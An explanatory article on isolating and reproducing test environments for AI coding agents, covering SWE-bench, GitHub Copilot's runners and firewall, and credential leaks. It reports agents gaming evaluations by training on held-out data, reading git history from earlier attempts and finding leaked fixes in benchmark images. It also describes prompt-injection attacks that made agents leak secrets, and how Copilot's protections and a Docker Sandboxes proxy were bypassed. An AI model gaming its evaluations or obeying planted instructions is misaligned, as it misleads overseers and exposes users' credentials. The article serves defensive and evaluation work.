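# Isolation and Reproducibility of Test Environments for AI Coding Agents

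## What validation environments, isolation and reproducibility are

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Programmers give agents bugs to fix and features to add. AI developers also give them large collections of practice tasks, to compare models or train new ones. In each case, the usual way to find out whether the agent's code works is to run tests on it. A *validation environment* is everything used in that check: the machine, its software, the files, the network access and the tests.

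Many validation environments are *ephemeral*, meaning that a service creates them for one job and deletes them when the job ends. Programmers used such environments before coding agents existed. In *continuous integration* (CI), a service automatically builds and tests a project whenever somebody proposes or merges a change. The job runs on a machine called the *runner*, and a file called the *workflow* specifies which steps to run, when, and with which permissions.

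A throwaway environment helps with reproducibility, because every job starts from the same state. It also helps with isolation, because an agent that runs harmful code may damage only a machine that was going to be deleted anyway. Neither property guarantees that a result is correct, because someone with permission to edit the tests can turn a failure into a pass even in a fully isolated environment.

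### One task from start to verdict

Sphinx, an open-source documentation tool, can extract the phrases of a manual for translators and list the places where each phrase occurs. Earlier, it could list the same place twice. The maintainers' fix removes the duplicates and sorts the remaining places, and the accompanying test passes only if they appear in exactly the right order.

Suppose a researcher turns this bug into a task for an agent. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents such a task as $(R, b, d, U)$: a repository $R$, a base commit $b$ (one saved version of the repository), a problem statement $d$ and the tests $U$. The run starts from an *image*, a stored file system that here holds Sphinx at commit $b$, just before the fix, along with Python and every library Sphinx needs. The *harness*, the software that gives the agent its task and tools and collects its work, starts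 a container from the image and hands over the bug report. The agent explores the repository, edits files, perhaps writes a script to reproduce the bug, and submits. Its work is now a patch $P$, a set of changed lines.

Then the *grader*, the code that decides whether the work passes, applies $P$ to a clean copy of the repository and runs the tests. The verdict $r$ is 1 if every required test in $U$ passes under $P$, and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of such tasks from real projects, has two groups of required tests: those that failed before the patch and must now pass, and those that passed before and must keep passing (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*).

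The formula mentions only the patch and the tests. The verdict depends on a good deal more:

- The model, down to the exact build. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, fixed the names of the hosted models they tested, but the build behind a name could still change at any time without their knowing.
- The harness, which determines what the model sees and which tools it can call. In an experiment by Lewis that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe, a change in how the harness managed context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, with the same model.
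- The commit. A slightly later one may already contain the fix.
- Dependencies, the outside libraries that the code needs. Ding and colleagues gave the grader a store of only those libraries that the reference solution uses. Of 15 patches that had passed before, 6 now failed, because they relied on other versions. (The team had picked tasks where this was likely, so the share says nothing about how common the problem is.)
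- Machine limits. On four JavaScript tasks in the same study the tests outgrew the container's 8 GiB of memory.
- The network. Nine stored evaluations disagreed with their offline reruns because the tests fetch a web address.
- Time, both the deadline and the clock. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) describes a test that schedules a job for every five minutes and checks that the next run is at least one second away. If runs start at random moments, roughly one in 300 will fail.
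- The tests: which ones count, and in which version.
- The grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions one that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People call an evaluation reproducible when somebody else can rebuild the same environment (a *rebuildable environment*), when the same patch gets the same verdict each time (a *repeatable verdict*), or when the same agent gets a similar score over repeated runs (a *stable score*). The Sphinx bug shows that an evaluation can have one of these properties without the next.

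Suppose the agent removes the duplicates by putting the places into a Python set, a collection that holds each item once, and does not sort them afterwards. Sets have no defined order. By default, Python picks a new random hash seed each time it starts, according to the documentation of mod_wsgi's *WSGIPythonHashSeed* setting, and the seed affects the order in which a program goes through the items. Cliffe (2022), in *Non-deterministic set ordering*, reported a two-line program that printed the same two items in an order that varied between runs. The Sphinx test has three distinct places, and only one of their six possible orders passes. So the same patch in the same image passes on some runs and fails on others, even though the environment can be rebuilt.

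A test that both passes and fails on the same version of the code is a *flaky test*. An evaluator can fix this one by fixing the seed. The unsorted patch will then fail every time if the seed produces a wrong order, but it will pass every time, despite being faulty, if the seed produces the right one. Even with a seed that exposes the bug, the agent's score can vary between attempts. If the same agent tries to fix the bug ten times, it may sort in seven of its patches and not in the other three. Each patch's verdict is fixed, but the result still depends on which attempt the evaluator runs.

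Ding and colleagues measured how often test verdicts change when the same patch is tested again. They took 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps a record of its versions. They ran each stored patch through its tests six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts, both on the same task. This is reassuring, but all the tasks came from three Python projects.

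Test results can be consistent on each machine but differ between machines. Seven evaluations of one task from the web framework Django passed all 42 of their reruns on the first machine. When a co-author repeated the experiment on a second machine with matching patches and commits, the same evaluations failed all 42. The second machine's logs contain database errors, but the team did not isolate the cause.

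Rebuilding an image can also change verdicts. When the team switched to a later, rebuilt set of images for the same tasks, the majority verdict changed in 16 of the 1,929 evaluations (0.83%). Eight of those had failed in every run on the old images and passed in every run on the new ones. The old images had version 7.4.0 of the test program pytest and the new ones had 7.1.2, which may or may not be the reason. Evaluators can guard against such changes by *pinning* the image, which means naming it by its *digest*, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the content changes. A pinned image always contains the same file system, while rerunning a build recipe a year later may install something different.

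A stable score is the hardest to get. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained finished programs from scratch, the new scores matched the recorded ones to within about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from fresh attempts by the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of about 0.0107, some fifty times as much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores of an unchanged agent on a whole benchmark can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that closely matching repeat scores may show only that the scorer is stable, not whether the agent is.

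A fresh environment removes some causes of flaky tests but not others. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) groups the causes into concurrency, test order, network, randomness, platform, external state, hardware and time. Replacing the container removes leftover files, but random numbers, the clock and test order can still cause flakiness in the new one. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code alone often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky, and that detection must also consider the execution environment.

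Agents may be making flaky tests more common. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and by humans in open-source projects. Its automatic screen marked agents' tests as possibly flaky more often (a rate of 0.435 against 0.301), mainly because of random values and file access. The screen can only identify possible flakiness, and confirming it requires running the tests.

### What isolation covers

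Isolation is easier to judge with three questions than with a single yes or no: what can leave the environment, what can enter it, and what carries over to the next run?

An agent can leak passwords, access keys and private source code from its environment, and it can change other files on the computer. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the fact that command-line agents run with the same permissions as the person using them. It treats two controls as mandatory: blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking network connections except to known-good destinations. An *egress allowlist* is a list of the destinations that an environment may contact.

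A test environment can let in a changed library, a hostile instruction in a repository's files that the model then follows, or the answer to the task. An allowlist gives limited protection against the last of these, because a connection that the build needs can also carry other content. Ding and colleagues cite engineers who saw agents retrieve code from GitHub through services for downloading libraries.

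Data left over from one run can affect the next. Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history (the record of past changes) from earlier attempts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a new sandbox for each session, since one that persists across users becomes a channel for contamination. Deleting the old sandbox addresses this problem, but it does nothing about an access key that has already been copied elsewhere.

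### Processes, containers and microVMs

How strong the boundary is depends on what the environment shares with its *host*, the computer it runs on. The important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to memory, files, devices and network connections.

| Form | Shares with the host | Has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files, network and the user's permissions | Its memory |
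| Container | Kernel | Its own view of files, processes and network |
| MicroVM | Hardware and the program that manages the virtual machine | A complete kernel |

A *container* is an isolated group of processes that uses the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough to let code escape. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would also have to get past the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) makes this case for microVMs and notes that Amazon runs its Lambda and Fargate services on them, but it cautions that security depends on the implementation as well as the design.

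Some forms of isolation fall between containers and virtual machines. gVisor keeps the container but puts a second, smaller kernel in front of the host's to handle most of the container's requests. Kata Containers runs a container, or a small group of them, inside a lightweight virtual machine. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), gVisor cannot run every program that an ordinary container can, and virtual machines use more resources. Start-up time also matters if every job gets a new machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) chose Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for that.

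### Privileged actors

A *privileged actor* is a person, account or agent that is allowed to change the workflow, the tests, the runner, the grader or the rules that protect them. Such an actor can make these changes without exploiting a kernel flaw to break through an isolation boundary. The roles that have these rights vary by platform.

The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine contains a harmless example. In August 2026, a legitimate correction to one public copy of the SWE-bench Verified task set removed a test from the required list for a task from the astronomy library Astropy. When Ding and colleagues regraded the stored logs with the new list, seven recorded failures became passes, although no patch had changed and no code had been rerun. Another public copy still has the old list, so the verdict on those seven patches depends on which copy an evaluator downloads, regardless of whether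 the tests run in a container or a microVM.

An agent can also exploit ordinary permissions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave agents a labelled data file for checking their models and kept a second, hidden file for the final score. In 10 of 312 runs, the delivered program broke the data rules, either by training on the labelled file or by computing statistics from the batch it was scoring. Those runs included the seven highest scores. The hidden file stayed hidden, and the agents read only what they had permission to read.

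Whoever designs the evaluation partly decides whether an agent counts as a privileged actor. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evaluation discards a patch's changes to test files before grading. Without that step, the agent could rewrite the tests used to grade it. Configuration files, a less obvious case, often sit in the working folder, where the agent may write. Some coding tools later run commands from these files outside the sandbox, so a permitted edit inside the sandbox can have effects outside it. NVIDIA therefore wants agents barred from changing these files, even with the user's approval, and leaves any edits to the user by hand.

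## GitHub's Copilot coding agent on a disposable runner

GitHub offers a coding agent that works inside a CI job. A programmer gives it a task, and the agent later proposes a change for people to review. The product is now called Copilot cloud agent, but older material, such as GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), uses the earlier name.

The agent runs on GitHub Actions, the CI service that ordinary projects use for testing, so each task gets a new machine that is discarded afterwards. But much of what affects the result is stored outside that machine, in the repository, GitHub's settings and caches.

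### One session from assignment to pull request

Suppose a maintainer of a tool like Sphinx wants Copilot to fix the bug with the duplicate places. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The maintainer assigns the issue (the bug report) to Copilot, or asks Copilot to open a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before merging. Microsoft's training course on the agent lists both ways of starting.
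2. GitHub Actions creates a runner. By default this is a standard virtual machine with Ubuntu Linux, which GitHub provides.
3. The runner carries out the project's setup steps, which install the tools and libraries that the code needs. They come from a workflow file called `copilot-setup-steps.yml`. As GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains, the file must be on the default branch, the main line of the project, and setup may take at most 59 minutes. If the steps do not fetch the project's code, Copilot fetches it when they finish.
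4. The agent starts work, with an access token of its own. It reads the code, edits files and runs the tests, while the maintainer can follow along in the session log.
5. The agent pushes its commits to a separate branch, and the pull request shows them.
6. The job ends and GitHub deletes the runner, along with any files that the agent did not push.

The tests in step 4 help the agent find its mistakes, but maintainers usually rely on the project's own CI to decide whether to accept the change. CI tests the pull request on other fresh runners, by default only after a person has approved the run. If the agent's environment lacks a library, the agent may waste time or report a false success, which CI will probably catch.

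GitHub suggests reusing an existing CI workflow to set up the agent's machine, which makes a patch less likely to pass in one environment and fail in the other. But an error in that workflow can then affect both environments. For example, if it installs the wrong version of a library, both sets of tests will run against that version.

### What is new and what carries over

| Part of the session | At the start of the next session |
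|---|---|
| The runner's disk, memory and running programs | New |
| Tools and libraries from the setup steps | Installed again, possibly in other versions |
| Cached downloads | Still there, if the workflow uses a cache |
| The repository, including the setup file | Still there, with whatever people have merged since |
| The agent's branch and pull request | Still there |
| Secrets and variables stored for agents | The same until somebody changes them |
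| Firewall rules and choice of runner | The same until somebody changes them |

The cache is the easiest of these to overlook. GitHub's example setup file saves the packages it downloads so that later jobs can fetch them from GitHub's storage. A new runner can therefore begin with files that an earlier job saved, and attackers have used shared caches to carry malicious code from one job into another.

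GitHub does not give Copilot the passwords and keys that a project has stored for its ordinary workflows. If the agent needs a key, for example to download a private library, somebody has to add it to a separate store for agents. The key then remains available in later sessions, even though each session runs on a new machine.

### What makes the setup repeatable

Copilot can identify and install the libraries a project needs by trial and error. GitHub warns that this can be slow and unreliable, because language models do not behave the same way each time, and that it may fail altogether if the libraries are private. Setup steps replace the trial and error with a fixed list of commands.

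A fixed list of commands can still produce different machines. GitHub's example, written for a project in TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript), contains lines of both kinds:

- `npm ci` installs the exact versions in the project's *lockfile*, which records every library the project uses, including the libraries that those libraries need. If the lockfile disagrees with the project's stated requirements, the command stops with an error.
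- `node-version: "20"` asks for version 20 of Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript. Any release in the 20 series will do, so two sessions a few months apart may get different ones.
- `actions/setup-node@v7` refers to a ready-made step by a version tag. The publisher of the step can move the tag to different code. The full hash of a commit always refers to the same code.
- `runs-on: ubuntu-latest` chooses the runner by a label. GitHub decides which version of Ubuntu the label stands for, and from time to time it switches the label to a newer one.

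Only the first of these lines fixes exact versions. To make runs more repeatable, developers can specify the exact Node.js release, use commit hashes for ready-made steps and request `ubuntu-24.04`. The runner will still change somewhat, because GitHub regularly updates the programs on its Ubuntu 24.04 image.

The project can keep the whole file system the same from run to run by running its tests in a container and pinning the container's image by digest. Docker (2026), the company that makes the container software of that name, did this in a sample project for agents in GitHub Actions. The sample is a small Java service that registers users. Docker planted a bug that made the service treat two email addresses as different if they differed only in capital letters. The runner was an ordinary `ubuntu-24.04` machine, but Maven, which built and tested the code, ran in a container pinned by digest.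 The agent wrote a test that exposed the bug, fixed the bug by changing one line, and reran all the tests. The run took 11 minutes and 16 seconds.

A pinned image does not receive security fixes until somebody updates the digest. Whether the extra stability justifies that delay depends on the use. Rebuilt images changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts that Ding and colleagues checked. A programmer fixing one bug may never notice a difference that small, but it could matter a lot to somebody comparing two agents whose scores are a point apart.

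If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and begins work with whatever is already on the machine. For example, if the package registry is briefly down while `npm ci` runs, the agent starts without the project's JavaScript libraries and may try to install them itself, perhaps in newer versions than the lockfile lists. Two sessions with the same setup file and task can therefore start from different states. Since July 2025, the session log has included the progress of the setup steps, so a maintainer can check it for failures.

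GitLab made a similar choice for the sandbox of its own agent platform. According to GitLab's guide to testing the sandbox, if it cannot start, the agent still runs without the network rules, and the job log shows a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can use a setting to make such jobs fail instead. Carrying on after a failed setup is convenient for a programmer who wants a patch quickly, but it is a poor default for an evaluation, because the results of a run without its libraries or network limits look much like those of any other run.

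### Machines that are not thrown away

Organisations can also run Copilot on their own machines, which GitHub calls *self-hosted runners*, for example to match their existing CI setup or to reach systems on their internal network. GitHub recommends using only runners that each carry out a single job. Most customers use software that creates such runners on demand.

A self-hosted runner that is reused between jobs starts faster, but it accumulates files and processes from earlier jobs. Suppose an earlier job installed a library for reading dates, and Copilot then writes code that uses the library without listing it among the project's dependencies. The tests pass on the reused runner but fail on any new machine. An old configuration file can also make a correct patch fail. A malicious program from one job may still be running when the next job starts, which could expose that job's code and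 keys.

The organisation also has to supply its own network controls. Copilot's built-in firewall does not work on self-hosted runners or on Windows, and GitHub blocks the agent on self-hosted runners until somebody turns the firewall off in the repository's settings. An organisation that moves Copilot to its own machines to keep it close to internal systems therefore loses GitHub's default limit on where the agent can send data, and the agent may have more data to send from there.

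OpenAI's Codex, another cloud coding agent, falls between a fresh machine and a reused one. According to OpenAI's documentation in late 2025, Codex ran a project's setup script in a container, saved the result and could start further tasks from the saved copy for up to 12 hours. A project could add a maintenance script to update its libraries whenever a task started from the copy, and Codex discarded the copy if the setup script or secrets changed. Later tasks start faster this way and share the copy's library versions, but a mistake in the copy affects every task that starts from it.

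A strongly isolated environment can still carry over changes from earlier use. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, keeps installed packages and other changes when a sandbox restarts, according to Docker's documentation. A user who wants a clean environment has to create a new sandbox.

### What the firewall covers

By default, a firewall limits which internet addresses Copilot can contact because, according to GitHub's documentation, surprising behaviour by the agent or malicious instructions to it could leak code or other sensitive information. The firewall always allows the GitHub addresses that Copilot needs. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds the services that supply operating-system packages, container images and libraries for common programming languages. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address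 and the command that tried to reach it.

The firewall has large gaps, which GitHub documents:

- It covers only the processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, the tool for running shell commands.
- It does not cover the setup steps.
- It does not cover MCP servers. These are programs that give the agent further tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Some of them are on by default, as GitHub notes on its page about the protocol.
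- It does not cover anything outside the GitHub Actions environment.
- Sophisticated attacks may get around it.

The firewall's gap for setup steps matters because installing a library often means running code from its publisher. Suppose a library contains hidden code that sends a project's files to an unknown server. If Copilot installs the library with a shell command during its work, the firewall should block the connection and report it, but it does nothing if the setup steps install the same library on the same machine, with the same files, a few minutes earlier.

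The gap exists because setup may need private servers that the agent should never contact. GitLab's platform has the same weak point. In the Japanese edition of its guide, GitLab warns that the setup script runs outside the sandbox and can read every variable in the job, including the access token of the user who started it. GitLab advises projects to keep the script short and to require a security reviewer to approve changes to it.

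How much an allowlist permits also depends on whether its entries are domains or full web addresses. If an administrator allows a domain, GitHub also allows every subdomain. An entry with a full web address covers only that path and the paths below it. For example, an administrator could allow one project's folder on a company's package server and leave the rest of the server blocked.

GitHub says that the firewall helps in common scenarios but is not a comprehensive security solution, which seems right. It will stop many accidents and simple attacks, and maintainers can see from its warnings that something odd has happened. But it cannot stop data from leaving through addresses that the agent needs, which always include GitHub's.

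### Why deleting the machine does not protect a credential

A credential, such as a password, access key or token, usually works from any computer. If somebody copies one during a job, the copy keeps working after the runner is gone, until it expires or its owner cancels it.

Attackers can use a leaked key within seconds. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 container images with decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not advertise them. In the first round, they put all 100 images on Docker Hub, the main public collection. Strangers used the first AWS key after 7.86 seconds, more than half of the AWS keys within a minute, 93% within five minutes and all of them within 15.

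These keys were in public images, which bots scan all the time, so the timing may differ for a key that leaks from a runner to one attacker or into a GitHub comment. Still, these times are short compared with an agent's session. Docker's sample run lasted over 11 minutes, so a key that leaked early in such a job could be in use well before the machine disappeared.

Attackers may also wait before using a leaked key. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication, and then the requests stopped for several weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in less than a day, which emptied the account. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that sellers hold working keys until they find a buyer. A week without strange charges after a leak is therefore weak evidence that nobody has the key.

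Giving credentials a short lifetime and restricting their permissions both help more than deletion does. GitHub gives each Actions job a token that expires when the job ends, so a thief has to use it while the job is running. A key for a model provider normally has no such limit. In the second round of the experiment, nobody ran a model with the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions.

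When a credential may have leaked, its owner has to replace it. Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, fixed a flaw that exposed customers' keys after a researcher found it. Daytona (2026) still told customers who had used its default sandbox image before the evening of 9 April to replace the affected keys and search their logs for activity they did not recognise, because anyone who had already copied a key could still use it.

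### Agents that leaked secrets in GitHub Actions

In 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that three coding agents could leak credentials from GitHub Actions jobs. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes the findings.

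All the attacks were *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The text was somewhere an agent has good reason to read, such as a pull request title or an issue comment. The agent followed it, collected credentials from its job and published them in a comment or a commit. The attacker didn't need a server, because both the instructions and the stolen credentials passed through GitHub.

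Some workflows start an agent automatically when anyone opens a pull request or an issue, so an outsider could trigger the attack without anyone else's help. With Copilot, someone on the project first had to assign the issue to the agent. This requirement gave less protection than it seems to, because the malicious text was invisible to people reading the issue on GitHub.

Guan got past all three of GitHub's run-time protections for Copilot. The first removed sensitive values from the agent's shell, but the agent could still read them elsewhere on the same machine. The second scanned for secrets but missed these values. The third, the firewall, did not stop the data because it left in an ordinary push to GitHub. Four credentials leaked, including GitHub's token for the job and a token for the Copilot service.

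Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Google paid a reward of $1,337. GitHub first described the finding as a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500. In March, GitHub published a security roadmap for Actions that includes more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections.

Narrower secrets would probably protect against this kind of attack better than the planned outgoing firewall. The firewall has to let the agent reach GitHub, which all three demonstrations used to get data out. Giving a job fewer credentials limits what an attacker can steal by any route.

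Docker's sample project uses GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that turns a written task into a GitHub Actions workflow, and runs the agent in a microVM on the runner. The agent can do almost anything inside the microVM, but its GitHub token can only read the repository and send requests to Copilot, so a hijacked agent could not use it to rewrite the project. A separate job opens the pull request and accepts changes only to files in the `src` folder.

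The division would not stop every leak, since an agent could still write a secret into a file in `src`. It also does not protect the tests, because it does not separate them from the code they check. The agent's new test was in `src` too. In its written task, Docker tells the agent not to weaken or delete existing tests, but people have to enforce that instruction when they review the pull request.

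### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A more thorough way to prevent key theft is to keep keys out of the agent's environment altogether. Docker Sandboxes does this on a developer's own computer. The developer stores the real key on the host, and the agent sends requests from its microVM with a placeholder. A proxy, which is a program on the host that forwards the requests, replaces the placeholder with the real key. The agent would not find the key even if it searched every file and process in the microVM.

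Someone must then decide which addresses may receive the real key. In Docker Sandboxes, this depends on a *kit*, a package of agent settings that may come from a third party. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, the developer has had to approve a kit's request to use a credential. Docker Sandboxes then records the service, such as Anthropic, and the addresses the developer approved.

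Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the software never rechecked the recorded addresses. He disclosed the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, and The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) summarises his analysis. For each request, the proxy checked only that the developer had once approved the service, then sent the key to whatever address the current version of the kit named. After a developer approved a kit's genuine request to contact Anthropic, the kit's next update could therefore name a different address, and the proxy would send the key there.

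Kennedy tried this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. He approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's address, then replaced it with a version that named his server. Docker Sandboxes did not prompt him for approval again, and the proxy delivered the key. The old approval still applied if he deleted the sandbox and created another.

The microVM boundary held throughout. The agent did not reach the host's files, and the raw key never entered the microVM. The key was on the host, as intended, and the proxy there sent it out because it followed the kit's settings. PCQuest makes the same general point about the flaw, that software can compromise sensitive information without escaping its sandbox.

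Pinning the kit by digest would have helped here as well. Kennedy put the changed kit at the same reference as the old one, so a developer who created a new sandbox received it without noticing. With a digest, the developer would have kept the old version until they chose to change it.

Kennedy first scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, then lowered the score to 8.2 because the malicious kit is a file that the developer fetches, not a service that an attacker reaches over the network. Under a newer version of the scoring system, he gave it 6.9 and Docker gave it 5.6. These two scores differ because Kennedy and Docker disagreed about whether the base score should count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That account is most of what a developer stands to lose. A stolen GitHub token often allows changes to the developer's repositories, and by default every sandbox on the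 machine uses the same stored keys.

An attacker still needed a developer to approve the kit first, and the approval prompt defaults to no. Kennedy tested only one of the 13 services that share the faulty code, though the others probably behaved the same way. Nobody had reported a real attack when he published.

Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which sends a credential only to the addresses the developer approved. PCQuest advises users to install the new version, review the kits they have approved and replace any key that may have leaked. The old logs are of limited use in identifying those keys because they recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection to an address, but not whether it had added a key to the request.

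## SWE-bench: rebuilding an old repository without its later fix

Copilot normally works on a project's current code, but a benchmark made from old bugs needs the code from just before somebody fixed each bug, and libraries that can still run it. It also has to keep the fix away from the agent, which several benchmarks failed to do.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The best model solved 1.96% of them when *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers confirmed as solvable. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the format to other programming languages, and SWE-Bench Pro applies it to longer changes in actively maintained projects.

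### From a merged fix to a task

Each SWE-bench task is built from a pull request that fixed a reported bug. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, SWE-bench includes only pull requests that the project merged and that also changed the project's tests. It splits each pull request into a *gold patch*, which changes the code, and a *test patch*, which changes the tests. The agent gets the bug report and the repository as it stood before the merge, but sees neither patch.

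SWE-bench runs the tests before and after applying the gold patch to find which must start passing and which must keep passing. For the Sphinx bug, the test that expects the places in exact order must start passing. The tests that must keep passing catch a patch that removes the duplicates but breaks another feature.

The gold patch, which is the original fix, is also used to check the environment. If it fails the required tests, something is wrong with the image or the tests, and an agent's failure on that task can't be used to judge the agent. In June 2024 the gold patch passed in 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks. This check can't detect a leaked fix, because the gold patch passes whether or not the image contains a copy of it.

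### Why old code is hard to rebuild

A project often specifies only the minimum version of a library, and the installer then picks the newest compatible one. Five years later, the newest version may lack a function the old code calls. Specifying exact versions helps, but each library has dependencies of its own, and some old releases no longer install on a modern system. The documentation of MiniSandbox, another tool for running SWE-bench tasks, warns that some tasks may fail in images that users build themselves, because of network limits, broken packages or project-specific problems.

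An installation can also succeed and still cause the build to fail later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a project with parts in Java, Python and JavaScript. The agent installed Node.js 17 without error, but that version comes with a newer encryption library that no longer offers an old hashing method DataHub's build tool needs. The build failed seven steps after the installation.

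SWE-bench's makers first relied on conda, a program that keeps separate sets of Python packages on the user's own computer. In SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) they call this "underspecified" in hindsight. They fixed the package versions in April 2024, but results still differed between platforms and between users' configurations. On 27 June 2024 they switched to Docker images, which they build in three layers:

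- A base image holds what every task needs.
- About 60 environment images hold the Python set-ups that several tasks share.
- An instance image for each task adds the project's code and any remaining dependencies.

The layers save evaluators from installing the same things thousands of times. By default, the harness stores the first two layers, which take about 100 GB, and builds the third when a task needs it. Storing everything avoids this rebuilding but took about 2,000 GB in 2024. Epoch AI later shrank a full set of 2,290 images to 67 GiB by sharing more between layers, and ran all of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one large GitHub Actions machine.

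A few tasks can still fail even with a correct patch. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) names two from Astropy that fail because of inconsistencies in the set-up. Some tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, sometimes fail because an outside address does not respond.

### Agents that build the environment

SWE-bench covers 12 projects, few enough for people to work out how to set up each one. Developers who want thousands of training tasks from hundreds of projects would like agents to do this work.

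*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents build test environments for 334 issues from 40 projects in nine programming languages. For each issue, the agent received the code, the problem description and the correct fix. It had to produce a working Docker environment and a test script that fails on the old code and passes once the fix is applied. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of the issues.

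All the pull requests dated from after July 2025, so age cannot explain the failures. In about 36% of attempts the image did not build. In another 18% the agent produced no test script that ran, and in nearly 13% the script passed on the unfixed code, so it did not detect the bug. Agents succeeded on 54.5% of the issues in Go, which has a uniform system for fetching exact library versions, while no model exceeded 15% in Java. A harness that divides the work among four cooperating agents averaged 30.6%, compared with 8.9% for a single agent working through the steps in order.

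Later systems have much higher reported success rates on other collections. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues set up between 80% and 94% of the projects in four older benchmarks. They count a project as a success if any of three attempts works, and the rates for single rounds ranged from 64% to 90%. Some of these benchmarks also have less demanding success criteria, and one requires only a single test to pass. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 75% on the first attempt, but on its own 112 tasks and with a language model as the judge. None of these rates is directly comparable with the 37.7%. A comparison using the same model provides better evidence of progress. With GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues raised the success rate on one benchmark from 46.3% to 70.4% by changing the harness.

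Their harness also tests whether a set-up can be rebuilt. Once the agent has everything working, the harness reruns the recorded commands in a clean container and accepts the set-up only if that works too. Li and colleagues tried a version that let the agent repair the live container without adding the repairs to the recorded commands. Two thirds of those set-ups worked at first, but only 37% worked when the harness replayed the commands, and 26% passed the benchmark's final check.

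### The fix inside the image

Git, the program most projects use to record their history, keeps every commit in a folder next to the code. Going back to an old commit changes the visible files but leaves the later commits in that folder. If an evaluator copies today's Sphinx repository and goes back to the commit before the fix, the folder still contains the fix. LogicStar, a company that repackaged SWE-bench's images, gives this as its reason for not building them that way.

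An agent can come across such a commit without breaking any rule. Searching the history for words from the bug report is an ordinary way to start on a bug, and in these images that search could turn up the fix.

SWE-bench's maintainers had tried to hide the later commits but missed some. In 2025, after users noticed agents reading them, the maintainers removed later history from the images, and they cleaned up further in early 2026. Copies that people had already downloaded did not change, so pinning an older image also preserves the leak. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that his team at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, was still using images from before the repair.

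Other benchmarks had copied SWE-bench's format along with the flaw. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered this when a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain that the team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and that the model had learned to look in the repository's history for the fix.

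They then found the flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where version tags could still lead to a fix. SWE-PolyBench's published images did not have the leak, but anyone who rebuilt them with the benchmark's build code would have reintroduced it.

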